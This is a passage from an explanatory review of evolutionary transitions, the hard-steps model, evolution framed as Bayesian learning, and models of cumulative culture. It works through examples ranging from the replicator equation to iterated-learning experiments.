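On this view, someone who compared the abilities of animals just before and just after a transition might find no difference. There is little evidence for this, however, because brains do not fossilize, and Barron and colleagues offer their account as a way these changes could have happened. In *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, Nejad Kourki (2025) adds an earlier "transition zero", in which unspecialized cells coordinated their behaviour before neurons existed. If that is right, even the first nervous systems took over a function that other cells had been performing.

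### Whether the transitions belong together

Critics have long complained that the 1995 list mixes different kinds of events. The genetic code and human language changed how information is transmitted, but neither turned a group of organisms into a new organism. La, Grochau‐Wright and colleagues note in *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* (2025) that Maynard Smith's first paper on the subject dealt only with new levels of individual, and that information transfer came into the theory later.

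*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) counts an event as a major transition only if it produced a new kind of individual. A group qualifies as an individual if its members can no longer reproduce outside it and have so little conflict among them that the group behaves like a single organism. Honeybee colonies meet both conditions, but human societies meet neither.

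| Origin of | 1995 list | 2015 revision | New individuals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cells | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the origin of genomes |
| Chromosomes | Yes | Part of the first cells | Part of the origin of genomes |
| Genetic code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eukaryotic cells | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plastids | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Part of eukaryotic cells | No |
| Multicellular organisms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
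| Colonies with non-reproducing members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partnerships of species that depend on each other | No | Only as limited transitions | Yes |
| Human language | Yes | Yes | No |

The narrower list makes it easier to find regularities. West and colleagues report, for example, that lineages have become permanently multicellular only where daughter cells stay together after dividing. Lineages in which separate cells gather into a body, such as slime moulds, have kept the ability to live as single cells. Biologists can check this rule against further cases.

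In *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, Saberi (2025) defends the narrower list by arguing that events belong in one category if they are similar enough for findings about one to apply to the others. The emergence of new individuals meets this criterion because every case involves cooperation and a division of labour. Changes in information do not, in Saberi's view, because "information" covers genes, neural signals and speech, which evolved under very different pressures. Szathmáry considers the two dimensions a strength of the theory and expects neither to explain everything alone. The two are often connected, as when cell memory made complex bodies possible.

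Saberi's objection matters to anyone using evolution as a guide to other learning systems. The transitions that produced new inheritance systems are the more relevant half of the list, but it is harder to draw general lessons from them. The better-understood half mostly concerns how groups suppress conflict, which has little to do with how a learner generalizes.

Saberi also argues that transitions in cognition differ in kind from transitions in life, because a new type of brain does not create a new level of individual. Cognitive transitions can still form their own category, which may include language. Saberi compares the five structures of Barron and colleagues with a list by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who define transitions by types of learning. Their list runs from simple changes in sensitivity, through two stages of learning by association, to imagination and finally symbols.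 The two lists roughly match, but Ginsburg and Jablonka think that selection favoured new types of learning and brain structure followed, while Barron and colleagues think the structure came first.

Barron and colleagues warn that lists of cognitive transitions tend to favour whatever makes humans unique. Mills and colleagues stress that the list of major transitions was never meant to show milestones on the way to human intelligence, and that many transitions, such as the formation of naked mole-rat colonies, have nothing to do with our origins. A forecaster who picks out only the events that led to humans will see a short series of dramatic breaks, regardless of what else was evolving at the time.

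### How sudden the transitions were

Szathmáry divides a typical transition into three phases. First a larger unit forms, then something maintains it, and finally further evolution transforms it. In multicellular organisms, cells that stuck together benefited from their greater combined size. Controls on cell division evolved next, and later some lineages began to set aside reproductive cells early in development. Szathmáry concedes that biologists cannot yet separate the phases clearly for every transition.

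Ordinary selection can drive such a sequence if each step brings an immediate benefit. Suppose an early cell has five essential genes, copies each one once and then splits in two, with each copy ending up in either half at random. A daughter cell misses a particular gene if both copies go to the other half, which has a probability of 1/4, so it receives all five genes with a probability of (3/4)⁵, or 24%. If two of the genes are joined together, the daughter cell needs only four separate pieces, and the probability rises to 32%. With all five joined, it is 75%. Chromosomes could therefore have evolved one link at a time. Longer chromosomes replicate more slowly, but in the models that Szathmáry cites they spread anyway.

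Szathmáry calls the gap between prokaryotes and eukaryotes the biggest known discontinuity in evolution. Yet the two groups overlap in genome size, at around 10,000 genes. Biologists still dispute whether the host cell could engulf other cells before it acquired mitochondria. Intermediate forms may have existed and died out, which would make even a gradual change look like a jump between living groups.

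Szathmáry raises the possibility of a "transitometer", a measure that could show whether a lineage is 20% or 90% of the way through a transition. This might be possible if transitions in evolution have something in common with phase transitions in physics, which remains an open question. Szathmáry does suggest some early signs that a transition is under way. Units that used to reproduce separately join up and benefit from each other's abilities, and something about how they inherit is also new.

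### The dispute over hard steps

A separate debate concerns how improbable the main steps towards humans were. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, because it depends on a few "hard steps" that are each unlikely to happen in the time available. On the rare planets where they all happen, the last one tends to come late in the star's lifetime.

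If a planet needs n hard steps, the probability of completing them by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ, so with three steps, twice the time makes success eight times as likely. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average time of the m-th step on the planets that succeed:

tₘ = m × T / (n + 1)

T is how long the planet is habitable, which more recent estimates put at five or six billion years for Earth. With six billion years and three steps, the last step comes after 4.5 billion years on average, which is about when humans appeared.

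A hard step is rare but not necessarily abrupt. The hard-steps model treats each step as instantaneous only to simplify the mathematics. Its candidate steps overlap only partly with the major transitions. Mills and colleagues discuss five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans. They question whether any of these was improbable.

The main evidence that these steps are improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues point out that other lineages may have taken the same step and then died out without leaving a trace. If *Paulinella* had lived and vanished a billion years ago, nobody would know that photosynthetic bacteria had become part of a host cell a second time. The first lineage to take a step may also have occupied the available habitats and so prevented others from following.

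Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to the slow rise of oxygen. The atmosphere contained almost none for roughly the first half of Earth's history, which ruled out eukaryotes and animals. Humans need at least 53–59% of today's level, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 9% of that history. Complex life may therefore have evolved fairly readily once conditions allowed it. This explanation removes the need to assume that each step was a lucky accident, though they do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

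Watson keeps the model and adds the time each step took to have its full effect, which reduces the estimate to two or three hard steps. Eukaryotes, one candidate for a hard step, existed for more than a billion years before their descendants included large animals. Another candidate is oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which left brief traces of oxygen in the atmosphere from as early as 2.9 billion years ago. Oxygen became permanent there only around 2.45 billion years ago, after a fast rise that came some 450 million years after this kind of photosynthesis evolved.

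## Evolution described as learning

Evolution can have an inductive bias only if it is a kind of learning. Several biologists and computer scientists think it is, and much of their case starts from an equation for natural selection that has the same form as Bayes' rule. If they are right, a major transition could literally change evolution's inductive bias, and theories of learning might help determine whether such changes are discontinuous.

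### Natural selection and Bayes' rule

The replicator equation describes how selection changes the make-up of a population:

p′ = p × w / w̄

Here p is a type's share of the population, w is its fitness (the average number of descendants per individual), w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population, and p′ is the type's share in the next generation.

Suppose 80% of the plants on a hillside have shallow roots and 20% have deep roots. In a dry year, each shallow-rooted plant leaves one descendant and each deep-rooted plant leaves three. The average fitness is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The shallow-rooted share falls to 0.8 × 1 / 1.4, or 57%, and the deep-rooted share rises to 0.2 × 3 / 1.4, or 43%.

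Suppose a learner gives one rule a probability of 80% and another 20%. It observes something that has a probability of 0.1 under the first rule and 0.3 under the second. The overall probability of the observation is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14, and Bayes' theorem updates the rules' probabilities to 57% and 43%. A type's share corresponds to the prior, its fitness to the likelihood, and its new share to the posterior. Average fitness corresponds to the overall probability of the data. Fitness, unlike a probability, can be greater than one, but this doesn't matter because only the ratio between the fitnesses affects the new shares.

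Harper (*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, 2009) and Shalizi (*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, 2009) independently pointed out this correspondence. Researchers still use it. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) gives the continuous-time version, in which the logarithm of a type's share grows at a rate equal to that type's fitness minus the average fitness.

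Harper and Shalizi both treat Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator equation. In the replicator equation, a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, whereas in Bayes' rule the likelihood of the data under a hypothesis doesn't depend on what the learner believes. Shalizi adds that Bayesian updating corresponds to selection with no source of new variation.

Mutation is such a source in real populations. If one seedling in a hundred switches root type by mutation, the shallow-rooted share after the dry year is 57.0% instead of 57.1%. The difference is tiny, but mutation can also create a type that did not exist before. Bayes' rule has no equivalent, because it cannot raise a prior of zero.

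In *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, Iacovacci (2026) therefore limits the correspondence to pure selection in infinite populations. He credits *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) with showing that mutation instead resembles a step in models of hidden states that change between observations. In that step, the learner shifts some probability from each possible state to the others before observing again.

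### What plays the part of bias

Initial shares act as a prior only for types that already exist. Over longer periods, the outcome also depends on which new types arise and how often. Mutations are roughly random with respect to what an organism needs, but development, the process by which genes build a body, turns them into a far from random set of bodies. Some changes in limb shape or wing pattern arise readily and others hardly ever do, as Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) note in *Evolutionary Connectionism*. (This is Richard Watson, not the Watson of the hard-steps model.)

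If two mutations would help a plant survive drought equally well but one arises ten times as often, most populations will end up with the more frequent one. The choice is like the one between "red" and "round" for the toys. In evolution, the distribution of variants that mutation and development make available largely determines which of two equally useful variants prevails.

This distribution can itself evolve. Watson and colleagues cite an analysis of a gene that controls how strongly two traits vary together. If selection keeps favouring increases in both traits, versions of the gene that link them spread, and later mutations tend to change both at once. In this sense, a transition changes evolution's inductive bias if it changes which variants are likely to arise. The changes in evolvability that Barron and colleagues describe would qualify.

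An equation that Iacovacci derives separates the effect of selection from the effect of new variants. For types with constant fitness, the change in average fitness over one generation is

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄ + E[w × τ] / w̄

Var(w) is the variance in fitness across the population, E is the average over the population, and τ is the average effect of mutation on the fitness of a type's offspring. In the plant example, selection contributes 0.457 and mutation 0.003. New variants therefore have little effect within a generation, but they matter in the long run because selection can only spread variants that mutation has produced.

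### How learning can guide evolution

Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 simulation shows how much the strength of a bias can affect what evolution finds. Each of 1,000 simulated individuals had 20 genes controlling 20 switches. A gene could fix its switch in the right position, fix it in the wrong one, or leave it open for the individual to set by trial and error. In the first generation, on average, half the genes were open and a quarter were of each fixed kind. An individual had up to 1,000 random guesses at its open switches. If it got all 20 right after i guesses, its fitness was

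F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i) / 1000

If it never did, its fitness was 1. Offspring inherited the genes but not the successful guesses.

Without open genes, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible individuals, and only one has a fitness above 1. An individual with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, so selection cannot build the solution step by step. Fifty generations of 1,000 individuals make 50,000 tries. Most likely none of them would find the solution, and the average fitness would stay at about 1.

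An individual with open genes can succeed without inheriting the whole solution. One with eleven correct genes and nine open ones has only 2⁹ = 512 settings to search. Wrong genes soon became rare in the simulation, and after 50 generations about 55% of genes were correct and 45% open. Turney gives the fitness of a typical individual at that point as about 11.6. In another researcher's later run of 500 generations, the share of open genes rose at first and then kept falling, though random mutation prevented it from reaching zero.

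Turney interprets open genes as a weak bias and fixed genes as a strong one. On this interpretation, the population first moved towards a weaker bias and later towards a stronger one. Learning helps early on, when most fixed genes are wrong. Once the right settings are common, individuals born with them have an advantage because they don't have to search for them.

Turney simulated individuals that had to classify 32 cases. Each individual's genes gave it a built-in answer to every case and a probability, called the bias strength, of relying on that answer when it conflicted with the training data. With errors in 1% of the training and test answers, individuals that relied entirely on learning would have an expected fitness of 0.73 out of 1. A population that could evolve its bias reached an average fitness of 0.92, with a bias strength of 0.79. With errors in only 0.1% of the answers, both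 scored 0.97. A strong, correct bias is therefore most useful when the data are unreliable.

In another run, Turney started the population with a bias strength of 0.86 and mostly useless built-in answers. No individual scored above zero until generation 559. During that time, random mutation slowly reduced the bias strength to 0.66, which was low enough for learning to make up for wrong built-in answers. Average fitness passed 0.5 within another 53 to 70 generations, depending on the error rate. A graph of fitness would show a long flat stretch and then a steep rise, even though the bias had been changing gradually. The scoring contributed to this effect, because an individual scored zero unless it classified all 32 cases correctly.

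### Evolving the starting point of a neural network

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) applied the same idea to neural networks by evolving the starting weights of small networks. In each generation, they trained the networks briefly with gradient descent and picked the ones that performed best afterwards. The next generation inherited slightly altered copies of those networks' weights from before training, so nothing the networks learned passed to their offspring. Selection still favoured networks that learned well, because it was based on performance after training.

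In one task the networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly and sing. Evolution did not improve their performance before training. But networks with ordinary random starting weights needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach a set standard, while networks evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Midler and Pan Vazquez tested networks every 250 generations and found that the number of passes needed fell steadily.

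Evolution also changed the order of learning. Ordinary networks first separated plants from animals, then birds from fish, and then individual species. Moderately evolved networks learned the two broadest distinctions together, and late in evolution the sequence disappeared. The architecture, data and optimizer were the same, so the evolved weights must have caused the difference.

These results show that selection can change how a network learns without changing how it performs at birth, so testing only untrained networks would have missed the change. Midler and Pan Vazquez measured the speed and order of learning, but did not test which rule the networks adopt when several fit the data. They also note that genes in real brains do not specify the strength of individual connections, whereas their method in effect does.

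### Linking what already occurs together

Watson and colleagues extend the comparison with neural networks to the major transitions. They call their theory evolutionary connectionism, after the approach in cognitive science that explains thinking through the connections between many simple units. Some neural networks learn by strengthening the connection between two units whenever both are active. Such a network tends to reproduce combinations of active units that have occurred before. It can also complete a partial combination or produce a new one with the same underlying structure.

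According to Watson and colleagues, natural selection changes the connections between genes so that genes it favours together come to switch on together. In their simulations, gene networks could store several previously successful body types and produce new combinations of familiar parts. Gene networks can also overfit, meaning they fit past environments in a way that makes it harder to adapt to new ones. Penalising connections reduces this problem, much as penalising complexity does in machine learning.

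In a transition, the links form between organisms that reproduce. Species that often thrive side by side can benefit from spreading together, and may eventually reproduce only as a unit. Suppose two partners do well if both cooperate, but either would gain by cheating. While they reproduce separately, mixed pairs keep forming and the cheats in them do best. If they reproduce as a pair, cooperative pairs can replace cheating pairs. A large unit can likewise replace another in one step, even if changing any single member would have done harm. Watson and colleagues describe this as a jump in the space of possible combinations.

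The links form gradually, because each has to survive selection on its immediate effects. Watson and colleagues propose that the links mostly preserve combinations that already occur, so they make little difference when they form. The theory therefore predicts that outcomes can change abruptly even though the bias changes gradually.

The support for this part of the theory comes from simulations, and Watson and colleagues call it preliminary. Their early model formed partnerships at random and worked poorly in large systems, because too many of the partnerships were better than none but far from the best. A later model did much better by letting communities settle before most partnerships formed and occasionally disturbing the communities. Only partnerships that held up across many settled states survived. The result therefore depends on an assumption about how often communities are disturbed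 relative to how quickly they settle, which may not hold in nature.

### Grouping as a choice between models

In *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019) extend the replicator equation to populations with several levels, such as cells within organisms. They prove that selection on such a population has the same mathematical form as Bayesian inference in a model with several layers. The share of cells of type i in organisms of type j corresponds to the joint probability of two hypotheses, and an organism's fitness is the average fitness of its cells.

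A transition to a new kind of individual adds a layer to this model or a new option within a layer. Bayesian statisticians choose between models of different structure by comparing their evidence, the probability of the data averaged over all the settings a model allows, with each setting weighted by its prior probability. A complicated model has low evidence if only a few of its many settings fit the data. In the evolutionary version, the evidence is the population's average fitness. Czégel and colleagues conclude that units will combine if doing so raises their average fitness.

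Suppose half the cells in a population have a fitness of 1 alone and the other half have 2, for an average of 1.5. In groups, their fitnesses are 1.6 and 1.8, for an average of 1.7. By this rule the cells should form groups. But cells of the second type would do better alone, and the rule does not explain what keeps them in the group. Czégel and colleagues acknowledge that something must keep the members' interests aligned, but they take the groups as given when they compare averages.

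They also leave out how a group comes to have heritable properties of its own. The theory can rank two structures but cannot predict how long a population takes to move from one to the other. Which structure is better changes exactly where the two averages cross, as the better solution did in Cui and colleagues' model of attention, but a population does not have to switch at that point.

In this theory, a transition does not necessarily change the inductive bias either. Comparing structures by their evidence alone means giving them all the same prior, and that prior stays fixed, as it did in the coin example. But if the learner is a single lineage, its bias does change, because the new structure affects how the lineage responds to later selection.

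Both this theory and that of Watson and colleagues deal mainly with the origin of new individuals, so their results do not apply directly to language.

### Major transitions as phase transitions

The physicist Vitaly Vanchurin and three co-authors do predict a jump. Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning*, start from the assumption that every evolving system minimizes some loss function. They relate the loss H to fitness φ by

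H = −T log φ

T is the "evolutionary temperature", a measure of how much chance affects evolution. It is higher in small populations, at high mutation rates and in erratic environments. If one type is three times as fit as another, its loss is lower by T × log 3, or about 1.1 × T.

The theory also sorts the variables of an evolving system by how fast they change. Over one generation, the environment changes fastest, an organism's traits more slowly, and its genes hardly at all. Transitions create new classes of variables that stay nearly constant while others continue to adapt.

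*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* (2022), a companion paper by the same four researchers, treats major transitions as phase transitions in the strict sense. It describes one system in two ways, as a collection of independent molecules and as a collection of organisms. Each description has a grand potential, a quantity that is lowest for the stable phase. The molecules have the lower potential at high temperatures, but the organisms do at low temperatures because sharing variables becomes beneficial. The transition happens at the critical temperature, where the two potentials are equal, much as water and steam can coexist at the boiling point.

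Vanchurin and colleagues worked this out only for the origin of life, and they chose the formula for the organisms' potential as an illustration. They then proposed relations between the physical and biological quantities under which the two potentials are equal. This shows that a phase transition is consistent with their framework, but not that one occurred. They argue that the same approach should apply to the origins of eukaryotes, multicellularity and societies, and write that the theory still needs testing against data.

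Even if the theory is correct, a transition could still take many generations, because the jump occurs as evolutionary temperature changes, in the limit of very many organisms. Vanchurin and colleagues also class the spread of any single beneficial mutation as a phase transition, on a much smaller scale than a major transition.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Machine learning normally starts with a loss function that somebody has chosen. Nobody chose one for evolution, but average fitness can sometimes take its place. When each type's fitness is constant, selection alone never lowers average fitness, because the variance in Iacovacci's equation cannot be negative. When fitness depends on the other types present, selection can make everyone worse off. Suppose cooperators have a fitness of 3 when they meet each other and 0 when they meet a cheat. Cheats have a fitness of 5 when they meet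 a cooperator and 1 when they meet another cheat. Cheats always do better, so they take over, and average fitness falls from 3 towards 1. The replicator equation describes this process correctly, even though selection is not maximizing average fitness.

Watson and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that some forms of learning, such as strengthening connections between units that are active together, do not use a measure of success either. The lack of an objective therefore weakens their theory less than it weakens Vanchurin and colleagues' theory.

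A changing environment poses a different problem. If a dry year triples the odds of deep roots and a wet year divides them by three, the hillside returns to 80% shallow roots after each pair of years. A Bayesian learner that had considered the rule "wet and dry years alternate" would soon be confident of it. The plants can do something similar only if mutation produces a type that adjusts its roots to the weather. Shalizi's results allow for fluctuations but require each type to have a definite long-run fitness. Turney's sequence from weak to strong bias also depends on fairly stable conditions, since instincts do not replace learning when the right behaviour keeps changing.

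A shared equation is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. If 80% of a family's savings are in an account that keeps its value and 20% are in one that triples, the shares become 57% and 43%, exactly as on the hillside and in Bayes' rule, but no inference has taken place. Iacovacci points out that the replicator equation describes the shares of any quantities that grow in proportion to their size. Iacovacci also objects that the Bayesian picture ignores chance, which can wipe out a useful type in a finite population, and that forces other than adaptation account for most evolution at the molecular level.

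Watson and colleagues have a better argument that evolution and learning share a mechanism in gene networks, because they compare how individual connections change, not just how shares of a population do. Selection and the learning rule push each connection in the same direction, and both do so because the change improves or stabilizes the network's output. But the evidence comes mainly from mathematical models and simulated genes, so it remains uncertain how closely living gene networks follow the rule.

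## Cumulative culture in humans and other animals

Human societies with language come last on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of transitions, and researchers explain this transition in two main ways. One explanation is that the learners changed, for example because a genetic change let people think in ways that earlier humans could not. The other is that transmission changed, and much the same learners began to keep and share more of what they knew. In *The Driving Forces of Cultural Complexity*, Fogarty, Wakano and colleagues (2016) ask which of these changes separates modern humans from Neanderthals, and describe the forces behind cultural accumulation as hotly debated.

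*Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), the introduction to a journal issue, describes a recent move from explaining human success by individual intelligence and imagination to explaining it by accumulated culture and cooperation in large groups. The difference matters here because only the older kind of explanation requires a change in how individuals generalize.

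### What counts as cumulative

Cumulative culture is socially transmitted knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term in 1993. It is usually compared to a ratchet, which turns forward without slipping back. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this accumulation requires learners to copy faithfully and to favour better variants, which they can do by copying whoever seems most successful. Populations sometimes lose accumulated knowledge. People in Tasmania lost several complex tools, probably because their population became too small or isolated to maintain the skills.

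Researchers don't agree on a test for cumulative culture. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, a 2025 reconstruction of the last 3.3 million years, cites one definition that requires increasingly complex repertoires and another that requires behaviour no single person could invent. A tradition can meet the first definition but not the second, since one clever animal may still be able to invent a slightly longer routine. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, report that some researchers see the process only in humans, others see it in other species too, and a few doubt that it explains much even about humans.

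The complexity test is also harder to apply than it looks. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that two standard pieces of evidence, the exponential growth in the number of scientific contributions and the descent of new machines from old ones, do not show that technology has become more complex. The number of inventions can grow without any of them being more complicated, and a machine can be simpler than its ancestor.

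### Other animals

Many animals have traditions. *The transition from animal to human culture* takes the older view that these traditions spread and persist but generally do not improve, though newer evidence has weakened that view. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) reports that humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* adds bees, chimpanzees and crows to the animals that seem able to build cultural complexity through social learning.

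In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, baboons reproduced patterns of squares on a grid, and each animal's output became the next one's input. Over 12 generations the patterns became more regular, with more tetrominoes, which are shapes made of four connected squares. The researchers also ran chains in which a single baboon kept receiving its own earlier output. In the second half of the experiment, the odds of a tetromino were 30% higher when the patterns passed between animals, so transmission had an effect beyond that of repetition by one animal. But the baboons had no problem to solve, so the more regular patterns were not an improved technique.

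In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compare human culture with animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance and parental effects. They conclude that animal cultures also accumulate change and that faithful transmission is not unique to humans either. They then consider seven other possible explanations of human success, such as the inheritance of acquired traits and the non-random generation of new variants, and argue that the key one is the open-ended range of what human culture can contain. Animal traditions cover a few activities such as feeding and courtship, while human traditions also include clothing, table manners and storytelling, and the list keeps growing. This resembles the difference between limited and unlimited heredity, applied to culture instead of genes.

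Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, argues that human culture is open-ended because people put new physical, chemical or biological effects to use. They can also improve a tool that uses effects they already know, as when they reshape a bow, but such improvement runs out when the design is as good as it can be.

If open-endedness is the real difference, the explanation again lies more with the learners themselves. Morgan and Feldman propose a cognitive basis for it, and ASU News reports Morgan's view that people can work through long sequences of nested steps, whereas animal cultures run into limits. Their argument against fidelity is less decisive. They show that other animals also transmit some things faithfully, but modestly higher fidelity in humans could still matter a great deal if culture accumulates only above some threshold of fidelity.

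### A threshold in the growth of knowledge

A simple equation shows how such a threshold could arise:

dK/dt = a + gK − λK

K is the population's stock of knowledge, counted in items such as techniques. The term a is the number of items people invent from scratch per generation, g is the number of further inventions each existing item leads to, and λ is the fraction of the stock lost each generation. (This λ is unrelated to the learning coefficient of singular learning theory.) *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing*, for example, includes a proportional loss term of this form in its model of culture and climate.

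If g is smaller than λ, the stock stops growing when losses equal gains, at K = a / (λ − g). With a = 1 and λ = 0.10, it settles at 50 items when g is 0.08 and at 1,000 when g is 0.099. When g is 0.11, gains exceed losses at every size and the stock grows without limit. Starting from nothing, the three populations develop as follows:

| Stock of knowledge | g = 0.08 | g = 0.099 | g = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
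| After 10 generations | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| After 100 generations | 43 | 95 | 172 |
| After 1,000 generations | 50 | 632 | 2.2 million |
| Eventually | 50 | 1,000 | No limit |

Only the difference between g and λ matters, so better transmission has the same effect as more invention. With g fixed at 0.08, cutting the loss from 10% per generation to 8.1% raises the final stock from 50 to 1,000, and cutting it to 7% lets the stock grow without limit. The equation has no term for how people generalize, so the learners' inductive bias can be the same on both sides of the threshold.

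The jump is in the eventual outcome, which populations take a long time to reach. After ten generations, the three cases in the table barely differ. At any fixed time the stock is a smooth function of g, and the function gets steeper as time passes, much as the curve for a magnet gets steeper as the magnet grows. When a population crosses the threshold, its knowledge keeps growing instead of levelling off as it does in populations just below the threshold, but there is no sudden gain.

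The equation is in the style of Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues, who argue in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?* (2008) that transmission alone cannot produce exponential growth. The equation gives the same result, because if existing knowledge does not help people invent (g = 0), even perfect transmission adds only one item per generation, or 1,000 items after 1,000 generations. Exponential growth requires culture to make people more creative. Enquist and colleagues also suggest that individual creativity increased before skill at cultural transmission did, because natural selection cannot favour that skill while there is nothing to transmit.

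Population size can also tip the balance. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, builds on a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich in which every newcomer tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

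−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is the typical loss in copying, β measures how much copies vary and N is the number of people. If α is five times β, skill accumulates in groups of 84 or more and decays in smaller ones, because a larger group is more likely to contain a lucky copy. The result depends on the learners' ability to recognize the best person. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* finds that population size matters more widely when a model guarantees that they can, however small that person's lead. In real groups small differences in skill may be hard to see.

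### Why growth may still level off

Mesoudi adds that a larger stock of knowledge takes longer to learn. British students learn mathematical ideas in roughly the order in which people discovered them, and even master's students learn no mathematics from after about 1900. Mesoudi cites an analysis of 294 scientists and inventors in which the age of peak achievement rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000, largely because training took longer. Since people have limited time, a population could in principle reach a point where its members spend all their time learning what is already known.

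The threshold in the growth equation disappears if learning gets harder as the stock grows. Suppose the fraction lost in each generation starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.001 for every 100 items in the stock. The three populations then settle at about 49, 270 and 1,090 items. The final stock still depends heavily on g, but it now rises smoothly with g, and no value of g makes the stock grow forever. Some innovations, such as better notation, make learning easier and so raise the level at which the stock settles. Whether human culture crossed a threshold or grew steeply but smoothly therefore depends on how the difficulty of learning changed in prehistory, which nobody has measured.

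Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, make a more basic criticism of models that only add and subtract traits. In these models, open-ended growth follows once gains exceed losses, so the assumptions already contain the result. The models also leave out the possibility that a society does better by simplifying what it has.

Their alternative represents a culture as a string of zeros and ones and the problems facing it as a second string. The more closely the strings match, the more effective the culture is. A culture of 1000 facing the problems 1010 needs one of its four digits changed to match, so its effectiveness is 0.75. Effective societies gain resources, which they use to change both strings. Longer strings offer greater rewards but take more resources to maintain. In most simulations the societies ran out of resources and stopped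 changing. Open-ended growth was rare, and more faithful copying alone would not have produced it. It required the culture and the problems to evolve together, with enough selection to keep them matched and enough randomness to keep disturbing the match.

### How learners' biases shape what they pass on

The growth equation tracks the number of items but not their content. A person learning from someone else sees only a few examples and has to guess the rest, as with the red balls and blue cubes, so inductive bias can influence the outcome again in every generation. Researchers study this with iterated learning, in which each learner's output becomes the next learner's data.

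Suppose each learner in a chain gives "red toys belong" a prior probability of 80% and "round toys belong" 20%. The learner sees one toy that distinguishes the rules, with a label that follows the previous learner's rule 90% of the time. The learner then picks a rule at random, with each rule's chance equal to its posterior probability. If the first learner believes "round", the probability that the next one believes "red" is 37%. It rises to 57% after two steps, 77% after five and 80% after ten. By then the first learner's belief has almost no effect, and the probabilities match the prior. If each learner sees more examples, the probabilities approach the prior more slowly but still converge to it.

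Thomas Griffiths and colleagues established this result. *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* (Thompson and Griffiths, 2021) explains that it lets researchers measure a bias by running a chain and recording its output.

The outcome is different if learners always adopt the more probable rule instead of choosing at random. Suppose the labels follow the previous learner's rule only 55% of the time. If the prior for "red" is 54%, a single contrary label is enough to make a learner adopt "round". Learners therefore adopt whichever rule their label supports, and over many generations each rule prevails about half the time. If the prior is 56%, one contrary label is no longer enough, so every learner adopts "red". Raising each learner's prior by two percentage points thus increases the share who adopt "red" from about half to all, which is a discontinuity in the population's behaviour by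 the definition used here.

A universal behaviour can therefore come from a weak bias. In the example, priors of 56% and 99% produce the same population, so researchers can learn little from its behaviour about how strongly any member prefers "red". Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016), in *Culture Shapes the Evolution of Cognition*, use this kind of reasoning to argue against the view that features shared by all human societies, such as common patterns in languages, must come from strong innate constraints. They conclude that researchers should assume weak biases by default wherever culture is involved.

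These chains have no right answer, but Thompson and Griffiths added one in an experiment with 1,250 people recruited online. Participants designed a virtual arrowhead by adjusting its length and width, and earned up to 1,000 calories on an imaginary hunt. Each saw the previous person's design for three seconds, rebuilt it from memory, tested four variations and submitted a final version. Each of the four environments had a different best arrowhead and 25 chains of ten people. The remaining 250 people only copied, and their designs showed which arrowhead people drift towards when success doesn't matter.

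Scores averaged 950 calories where the best design was close to this preferred shape and 856 where it was furthest away. The chains stopped improving after the third generation, when they had settled, on average, about a third of the way from the preferred shape to the best one. For example, where the best arrowhead was 30 pixels longer than the preferred one, a typical design was only about 10 pixels longer. Simulated learners with the same number of tries but no bias reached the best design in all four environments. In *Inductive Biases Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Thompson and Griffiths (2019) had found the same pattern among 1,000 other participants, with average scores ranging from 948 to 794 calories.

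The mathematical model behind the experiments connects bias with fidelity. It predicts that a chain settles at

μ + b(θ* − μ)

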